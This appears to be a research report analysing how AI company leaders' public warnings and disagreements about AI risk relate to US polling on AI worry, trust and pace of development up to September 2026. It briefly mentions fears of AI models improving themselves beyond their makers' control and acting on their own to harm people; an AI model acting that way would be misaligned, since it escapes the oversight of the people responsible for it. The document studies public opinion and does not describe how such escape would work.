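Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) is the main evidence that insiders' words can shape public talk about AI. It uses Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and the theory of social amplification of risk, which holds that people and organisations make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. Neri and Cozman found that tweets linking AI with risk were mostly about existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. They concluded that experts taking public positions, rather than actual disasters, had driven this talk.

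Two famous warnings came around that date. In October 2014 Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Hawking was not an AI insider, so part of this influence may have come from celebrity rather than knowledge of AI. The timing also doesn't prove that the warnings caused the tweets.

There were also few AI disasters before 2018. By 2026 there had been real incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face, which seemed to persuade Engagious's focus groups more than the names of AI leaders had. Neri and Cozman's conclusion may therefore apply to a period when the public had little besides experts' warnings on which to base its views.

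Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared experts and ordinary users who posted about AI on Twitter. Both groups were optimistic, though the experts were more negative. Pew's 2024 surveys instead found experts far more hopeful than the public. The studies are seven years apart and defined experts differently, and people who post about AI are probably more enthusiastic than the general public.

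In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) study disagreement about AI using millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They conclude that people make sense of AI through three debates, about how developers build it, whether it resembles a tool or a mind, and how to use it. The main question in the third debate is whether to slow AI down or speed it up. They add that it is difficult to promote nuanced positions when people default to a familiar frame. The study was designed to build a theory rather than test one, so it does not show how many people think this way.

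Who gets heard may also depend on the platform. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports that posts about AI layoffs from the side of capital and the side of labour spread unequally on X (formerly Twitter). A follow-up with 647 Reddit posts did not find the same imbalance. This may be because X's algorithm favours accounts with many followers, whereas Reddit users vote posts up or down within each community. If so, famous insiders will dominate on X more than elsewhere, and studies of X will overstate their influence on the public. However, the Reddit test compared whole communities rather than individual accounts, so the difference could come from the method.

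### Balance in reporting on AI

*Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the classic study of false balance, examined 636 articles about global warming published by four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to the position of most climate scientists. Although the newspapers had followed a normal rule of fair reporting, they misled readers about the science.

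For AI, whether equal coverage of two views reflects expert opinion depends on the question. Researchers are split on whether there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, so quoting one worried and one unworried researcher on that question is fair. But most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted safety research to have a higher priority, so giving equal room to someone who wants it to have a lower one would be false balance.

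Journalists often describe the dispute as "doomers" against "boosters", which is misleading in another way. A story that quotes only Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and LeCun, who calls the idea nonsense, leaves out the researchers between them, including those who give a 5% chance of catastrophe and the many who expect good outcomes but still fear a terrible one. Without the counts of expert opinion that Koehler gave participants, a reader of such a story could reasonably assume that AI researchers fall into two camps.

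Some critics want reporters to drop the extinction debate, not balance it better. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction has displaced proven harms. It notes that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, but that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction. This shows that existential risk entered official language, but not that other risks were dropped. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals largely with present uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Stories about the dispute between doomers and boosters do leave out present harms, but news articles on jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination far outnumber those on extinction.

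*Q&A* (2023), in the Columbia Journalism Review, suggested that AI becomes an existential question simply because experts are debating whether it is one. Their disagreement is a good reason to report the debate, but it doesn't determine how much space each side should get. A few persistent experts can keep almost any debate going, as those who denied human-caused climate change did.

A debate between two insiders can also hide what they have in common. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three presented AI's impact as unavoidable and only its direction as open, often with comparisons to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that this served the large technology companies,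 and that journalists should have given more space to people who oppose how companies are deploying AI. Amodei and Huang both sell AI or the chips that run it, so a story that quotes only them is unlikely to represent people who don't want the technology at all.

Reporters could explain why the experts disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to extract optimists' and pessimists' arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It concludes that the speakers disagree mainly about what will cause what, what will happen, and what intelligence and control are, and less about morals. The method covers only the reasons that speakers gave in public. A reporter could write, for instance, that LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether an AI trained to follow instructions could acquire goals of its own. Readers could then look for evidence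 on that question instead of choosing which scientist to trust.

### Who notices the disagreement

Article counts show what people could have read, but some readers may have seen only one side. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets that an independent website had rated for political bias. In coverage of AI safety, right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous abilities that could cause mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning outlets focused on systems that don't work well enough, such as chatbots with weak safeguards. This contrast is based on examples rather than a count. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles, a small difference in the same direction.

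If Americans mainly read outlets that share their politics, Democrats and Republicans may see different warnings about AI. A gap between the parties in a poll could then seem to show that they interpret the same warnings differently, even if both groups would react identically to the same article.

There is little survey evidence on whether people notice insiders' disagreements. Most participants in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, but focus groups are too small to measure national awareness. Pollsters often ask how much people have heard about AI in general, and someone could answer "a lot" after hearing only about chatbots and homework.

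Questions about particular statements would be more informative, but people sometimes claim to remember things they never heard, to be agreeable or because the statement sounds familiar. Pollsters can correct for this by including an invented statement. For example, 30% of people might say they heard Amodei's warning, and 12% might say they heard the invented one. If people who missed the real warning also claim to have heard it 12% of the time, the share who really heard it is (30 − 12)/(100 − 12), or about 20%.

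Suppose the share of people who actually heard Huang's denial was also 20%. If hearing one statement had nothing to do with hearing the other, 4% of people would have heard both. If the same people heard both because they follow the news closely, the figure would be 20%. The real figure is probably in between, because some people follow all AI news and others follow only outlets that favour one side.

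Even a strong reaction to the contradiction would then be hard to see in national polls. If hearing both statements raised a person's P(doom) by four points more than their separate effects combined, the national average would rise by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. With answers as varied as those in the 2024 survey of arguments, a poll of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points on that average. Pollsters should therefore expect no detectable change in the average, whether the few people who noticed the dispute were alarmed or unmoved by it.

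## Opinion polls on AI risk and trust up to August 2026

Polls rarely show the effect of a single dispute, but they can show how opinion changes over several years if pollsters keep asking the same question. Few have done so for AI, and the research group Our World in Data notes that most surveys provide only a snapshot. The most useful series are American and begin in 2021 or 2023, so they cover most of the period in which AI insiders have publicly contradicted each other.

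### How soon people expect advanced AI

Even before ChatGPT, Americans expected human-level AI soon. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, respondents saw a 54% chance of such machines within ten years. In 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw a 50% chance of reaching a somewhat harder goal by 2047.

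Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the public think about AI?* that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Yet 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, so people can evidently be surprised by progress without bringing their forecasts forward. In the same survey, 44% said they hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence, although company heads had been saying so openly. Many people therefore could not have noticed a contradiction about superintelligence.

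More recent polls conflict. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 49% of Americans expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, which expert-level AI should be able to do. The median member of the public said 2037, the median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 2028. The polls used different samples, but they also asked different questions. "Expert-level" is open to interpretation, while the software question described a specific achievement.

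A YouGov (2026) survey, conducted from 31 March to 2 April, shows a similar gap among the same respondents. Of those surveyed, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. But when asked to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, now and in ten years, respondents gave nearly the same answers for both dates. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was better now and 28% thought it would be better in ten years. The largest rise was nine points, for diagnosing medical conditions. Many Americans seem to accept the idea of superior machine intelligence without expecting it to do much that current AI can't.

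The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and the public how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where a technology of the decade scores 7 and a technology of the century scores 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. If insiders' talk of imminent AGI changed the public's expectations during those months, it did so very slowly.

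### Worry since 2021

The two longest poll series on worry about AI measure different things. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table shows the share of Pew respondents who were more concerned than excited and the share of YouGov respondents who were very or somewhat concerned, alongside notable events shortly before or during each survey.

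| Survey dates | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned about the end of the human race | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | | A year before ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | 38% | | OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
| April 2023 | | 46% | GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a six-month pause (March) |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | | Company heads signed the extinction statement (May) |
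| August 2024 | 51% | | AI employees published the "right to warn" letter (June) |
| November to December 2024 | | 36% | LeCun dismissed the danger as "complete B.S." (October) |
| March 2025 | | 37% | Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI (January) |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% | Amodei warned of heavy losses of entry-level office jobs (May) |
| March to April 2026 | | 45% | Amodei's essay on five dangers (January) |
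| June 2026 | 52% | | Amodei asked for a government power to block releases (June) |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center (2026). The YouGov figures come from several of YouGov's own reports, except the late 2024 figure, which MarketingProfs reported.

Pew's measure of concern jumped 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In August 2026 The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) correctly described concern as "up sharply from 37% in 2021", but the whole rise had happened by August 2023. Pew's 2021 question, unlike the later ones, described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. The wording probably mattered little, since the figure moved by only one point when Pew dropped the description.

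During the eight months of the jump, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much better model, thousands of people signed the pause letter, and the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement. Two polls cannot show which of these mattered. The period afterwards is more informative, because this measure stayed flat for three years while insiders went on warning and contradicting one another. Their statements may have had little effect on it, or may have offset each other.

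Concern in YouGov's polling series on AI and human extinction peaked in April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. It fell ten points by the end of 2024, then recovered almost completely. The fall and the recovery are both larger than chance would explain in samples of this size, but the two-point rise from June 2025 to spring 2026 is not. The fall counts against the idea that repeated warnings steadily increase fear, since Hinton and others were still giving them.

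Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University shows a similar dip in worry. According to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In all three series, worry in 2026 was therefore within a point of its 2023 level. A reader who saw only Gallup's last two figures would see an eight-point rise, and one who saw only Pew's would see no real change.

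The national figure stayed flat, but opinion shifted considerably within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that between 2023 and 2026 the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults went from being the least concerned age group to one of the most concerned.

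Even in 2023, young adults were the age group most worried about extinction. In YouGov's second poll that April, 60% of under-30s were concerned that AI would end the human race, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Young people could therefore be fairly positive about AI in daily life and still worry that it might cause human extinction.

### What people worry about

In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked about fifteen other possible results of AI, showing each respondent ten of them. Extinction ranked far below all fifteen, six of which are in the table.

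| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 46% | 74% |
| Human jobs replaced | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Far fewer people treat AI as a voting issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted in May and June 2026 for The Argument, a US magazine. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction,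 so they were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

One reason may be that people expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In YouGov's survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46% expected negative effects on society, while 28% expected them on their own lives. AI also competes for attention with problems that people face every month. In a poll of 18- to 34-year-olds reported in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, petrol or utilities, including 40% who were extremely concerned.

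The question's format also contributes to AI's low priority. A voter who can name only two issues could put AI third, and a voter who fears losing a job to AI could reasonably answer "the economy". Low priority therefore doesn't show that people disbelieve the warnings. Jain expects opinion to harden if the danger stops being theoretical, and compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little hint of how strongly Americans would react until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

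### How wording changes the answers

People report more worry about human extinction when a poll names a cause. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov asked 1,000 adults how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons, 66% about world war and 46% about AI. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also worry that the human race will end, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. The 46% for AI probably includes people who would never have raised the subject themselves. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, slightly below the share for AI alone, though that difference could be chance.

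Comparisons between separate polls are even less reliable. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* covered a late 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll in which most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. That share is far above the 27% in The Argument's poll, but the two polls differed in date, sample and wording.

Question wording does not always affect poll results. YouGov's first April 2023 poll, with 20,810 respondents, asked about AI and extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that the earlier question had made people give more worried answers. The second poll dropped that question and found the same share of people worried, 46%.

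YouGov also randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. The first asked whether they supported one, the second mentioned the technology leaders' letter and its fears, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%. Of these polls, this one came closest to comparing a warning alone with a warning and a rebuttal, and the rebuttal made no visible difference. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could easily have missed a real effect of five points. The critics were also anonymous, and the question measured support for a policy rather than belief in the danger.

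### What else could explain the trends

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) presents company heads' warnings alongside the public's fear. The polls can't confirm that the warnings caused the fear, because several other possible causes occurred around the same time.

People may become more worried as they use AI. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI tools. In August 2026, 78% of the most frequent users wanted to pause or slow AI development, compared with 72% of all Americans, according to Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). But growing use cannot fully explain changes in worry. Dupont and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than once rose from 20% to 35% between 2023 and 2024, while worry about extinction fell. Frequent users are also younger, and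 younger people worried more about extinction anyway. By August 2026, daily users were about as worried about AI in general as other Americans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users and half of all Americans were worried.

Fear of job losses better fits the change among young adults. Between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. In the Axios poll, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, though Axios notes that research suggests actual losses are lower.

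But insiders may be partly responsible for the fear about jobs. Amodei's predictions about entry-level office work concern the jobs that young graduates want. Altman and Huang have tried to calm these fears, with little success according to TechRadar (2026), though nobody can know how worried young people would have been without their reassurances. The share of workers of all ages who fear for their own jobs, hours or pay hardly changed. It was 34% or 35% in four surveys from 2023 to 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 36% in spring 2026.

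Politics could also explain why Americans became more pessimistic about AI. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. President Trump took office during the rise, visibly on good terms with the heads of several technology companies. By spring 2026, 51% of Democrats expected negative effects, compared with 41% of Republicans. But Altman made his claim about AGI and Amodei gave his warning about jobs in the same months as the rise, so the effect of politics cannot be separated from that of insiders' statements by timing alone.

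People in other countries hear some of the same statements but react differently. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. Axios calls the fear of AI largely an American phenomenon and cites a Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China viewed AI favourably. Insiders' statements evidently aren't enough to produce American levels of worry everywhere, although people abroad may hear fewer of them.

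People in different countries can feel differently about AI and still agree that it needs careful management. *Additional data analysis results* compares GovAI's US survey with an earlier European one. In Germany, 91% agreed that AI and robots require careful management, as did 93% in France and 91% in the UK, but only 82% in the US. Most of that gap comes from the 12% of Americans who said they didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% of Americans agreed, close to the 94% to 96% in the three European countries.

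### Whom people trust

Americans trust AI companies more than they trust their government, but don't trust either much. In GovAI's 2018 survey, on a scale from 0 to 3, trust in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest averaged 1.33, and trust in the federal government averaged 1.05. For developing AI, university researchers and the US military scored highest, at 1.56 each, and Facebook scored lowest, at 0.85. In May 2026 Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measured net trust, the share who trust an organisation to use AI responsibly minus the share who do not. AI companies scored −14 and large technology companies −18, and the federal government also scored lower than AI companies. Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores.

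Trust has changed less. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell further, from 30% to 20%. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI was 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026 in Fox News polls, a difference that may be due to chance.

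Trust has also become more partisan. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but the gap was 12 points by 2026 (Axios, 2026). Political filtering would produce this pattern, but so could attitudes to the Trump administration, even if respondents had not listened to Altman.

The best figures on trust in named leaders come from an August 2026 poll that the research firm Generation Lab ran for CNBC. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports a sample of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. Respondents said whether they trusted each of nine people to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) lists most of the results.

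| Executive | Company | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Huang ranked between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Amodei scored lower than Altman or Huang. He warns more than they do, but he is also less famous, which explains his score at least as well. The "trust" and "don't trust" figures in *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they didn't know. Someone who has never heard of Amodei would probably choose "don't trust", and Amodei received far less news coverage than Altman in 2025. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 companies in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, which would be surprising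 if people were widely suspicious of its warnings.

Distrust of these executives is not new. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) traces the backlash among young people to a decade of declining trust in technology and social media firms. This supports Amodei's argument that the industry's crisis of trust is older than its warnings about AI, though he has an obvious interest in making that argument.

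### Whether people think AI leaders are honest

Before September 2026, no pollster appears to have asked a national sample of Americans directly whether AI leaders say what they really believe about AI's dangers. Questions about whether people trust these leaders to act responsibly combine honesty with competence and good intentions, so a low score doesn't show that people think Altman or Amodei is lying.

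The closest evidence comes from *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), for which the US polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026 and sorted them into categories. One question quoted Musk's warnings that AI is an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Many respondents took the warnings seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risks, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most people to manage them.

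These answers resemble the experiments on climate scientists with large houses, in which inconsistency hurt the speaker much more than the advice. They are weaker evidence, because everyone heard the same quotation and strong feelings about Musk, both positive and negative, dominated the answers to another question about him. When describing their general feelings about AI, a few respondents also said that even its builders did not seem to be in control. The alarm hypothesis predicts this reaction, but Slingshot Strategies does not say how many people had it.

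Respondents were more impressed by an insider that had given something up. Slingshot Strategies told them that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company and turned to OpenAI. People in both parties praised the refusal, and some took the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. The refusal may have been more credible than a warning because Anthropic appeared to lose something by it. But many respondents also opposed surveillance and AI in warfare, so they may have been praising Anthropic for agreeing with them.

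## The call for a slowdown in September 2026 and the polls that followed

In September 2026, AI insiders issued and disputed a warning within about two weeks, and pollsters interviewed Americans during and soon after the dispute. Earlier polls were usually months apart, so any change between them could have had many explanations. The September polls came much closer to the statements, but most of their questions were new, so there are few earlier figures to compare them with.

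### The warning and the replies

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

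The experiments on speakers with a stake suggest that Coxon should have been fairly persuasive. He gave up his job. He had also worked on making models more capable, so listeners could not easily attribute his alarm to a safety researcher's outlook. And he vouched for the sincerity of the people he was accusing, which a critic has little motive to do.

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Murphy reported its length as 3,800 words. One of Amodei's main worries was that models could improve themselves faster than companies can learn to control them. He described Anthropic's strategy until then as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. He now thought the risks called for "even more prudence", and he promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check Anthropic's safety practices.

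Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would accept similar outside checks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed.

The call was less surprising than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had already raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in early June, and in a late July interview Altman had said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. In an August interview, however, he complained that the industry had dwelt too much on risks. Whether his September statement surprised people would therefore have depended on which interview they had heard.

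President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within a day. On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down. About a week after the essay, Huang made his "0% chance" remark and suggested that the people warning about AI had ulterior motives.

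These replies challenged different parts of the warning. Trump denied the danger. Huang denied that it would arrive by 2030 and questioned the speakers' motives. Sacks's reply could hold even if the danger is real, because it rests on the gap between the companies' words and their conduct. Amodei usually answers that a company that slows down alone only falls behind. That answer is weaker once the heads of his main American rivals say they agree, although none of them can speak for developers in China.

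Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether the companies were handling it responsibly. A listener who accepted their shared view of the danger and Coxon's view of the companies would have ended the week worried about AI and distrustful of the people building it.

### How many people saw a danger

Public First, a London polling firm, began interviewing for Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) report the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the source for one of the other two polls in the table. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the other, by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the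 University of Chicago's NORC.

| Pollster | Interviews | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 US adults online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 US adults online and by phone | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
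| Quinnipiac | US adults, results published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for Public First and 2.9 for AP-NORC.

Politico's 63% figure includes people with very different beliefs. Someone who put the chance at 5%, like the median AI researcher, could reasonably call the risk moderate given what is at stake, and so could someone who put it at 30%. The 37% who chose "significant" or "almost certain" are a better measure of how many people expect the worst. That is ten points above the 27% who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll in May and June, but that poll covered registered voters and used different wording, so the gap doesn't show that the share rose.

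Quinnipiac's 73% is even easier to misread. In spring 2026 YouGov found 45% of Americans concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, but the 28-point difference between the polls is not a reliable measure of how much concern grew. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, and people can agree with that without expecting extinction. Quinnipiac also uses live interviewers who phone a random sample, while YouGov surveys an online panel.

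On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported similar worries. Most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. They were optimistic about AI's potential in science but worried that it could hurt jobs.

### How fast people want AI to develop

In the polls, more people want AI to slow down than to continue at its current speed, but how many more depends heavily on the answers offered. Public First gave people two statements. The statement that AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks was chosen by 48%, and 31% chose the statement that companies should continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while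 47% wanted them to slow down.

Politico's poll had no clear option for people who wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. If the two samples held the same opinions, the 47% who chose "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll would have split in Politico's, with about 18% of all respondents choosing "pause" and about 29% choosing to continue or giving no answer. Depending on the poll, a reporter could write that 48%, 64% or 77% of Americans agreed with Amodei. In August, before his essay, Just Capital found that 72% wanted to pause or slow AI.

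The most popular option in the Quinnipiac poll was close to what Amodei had asked for, but this doesn't show that he persuaded anyone, because a majority already held that view in August.

### Comparisons with earlier waves

Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives gives the best comparison over time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March under the same title as the September results, reports interviews with 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March and includes the April 2025 figures.

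| View of AI in day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion worsened by eleven points before March, and later polls showed no clear change. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the margin on a change between two samples of that size is nearly five points. The September dispute may therefore have shifted opinion by three or four points without the polls detecting it, but they would have detected another shift of eleven points.

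The question is also a poor test of Amodei's message, which was about catastrophe. Someone who became convinced in September that AI agents might take over the internet could still expect AI to help with homework and emails, and so give the same answer as in March. Quinnipiac did not report an earlier figure for its question on human survival, and its March release has no question on AI leaders.

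Two pairs of Quinnipiac figures from March and September don't show trends because the questions were different. In March, 80% said they were concerned about AI, and in September, 73% were concerned about human survival, which does not mean that concern fell. In March, 76% trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, and in September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

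There is no sign that the party gap in views of AI widened after Trump's reply, since the gaps in the September polls were about the same size as those in March. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, and 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Politico poll that month, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The comparison is rough because the polls asked different questions.

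The split between left and right grew over years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, this rise would add only about five points to the national figure. The timing fits political filtering, because Trump returned to office during this period. It also fits a general loss of confidence in large technology companies among liberals, which could raise concern without any message from an AI insider.

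Republicans did not simply follow Trump either. A majority of them thought AI was moving too fast, and 44% of Trump voters favoured a pause. According to Labow, similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. The parties differed more on how much priority to give to limiting environmental harm and to competing with other countries. Trump argued against slowing down because of competition with China, so political filtering could explain part of the gap on competition. It is less likely to explain the gap on the environment, where the parties disagreed long before AI became an issue.

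### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

The Politico poll appears to be the first national poll to ask whether AI leaders believe their own warnings that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents said the leaders genuinely believe them, and 26% said such statements are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so gave neither answer. The critics who call these warnings advertising therefore hold a minority view, shared by about 530 of the 2,064 people interviewed.

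The choice between sincerity and marketing leaves out some common views. A person may think both that Amodei believes his warning and that it helps him sell Claude. Someone else may think he is sincere but wrong.

Public First finished its interviews on 15 September, several days before Huang questioned the speakers' motives on television. Respondents might have heard Coxon, Amodei, Altman and Musk warn of danger and the president deny it, but they hadn't heard Huang's reply. The 26% therefore measures suspicion of the warnings before the main attack on them by another insider. Repeating the question in the same words in October would have given the best available estimate of that attack's effect. Asking whether people thought Huang's denial was sincere would also have helped.

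### Trust in AI leaders

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none. Half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders believed their own warnings. If the two samples held the same opinions, at least 24% of Americans thought this and also distrusted the leaders, since 50% and the 74% with little or no trust add up to 124%.

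The reason may be that trust in a leader covers much more than honesty about danger. A May poll gives some idea of what people suspect. CBS News (2026) listed several aims and asked whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each one.

| Aim | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
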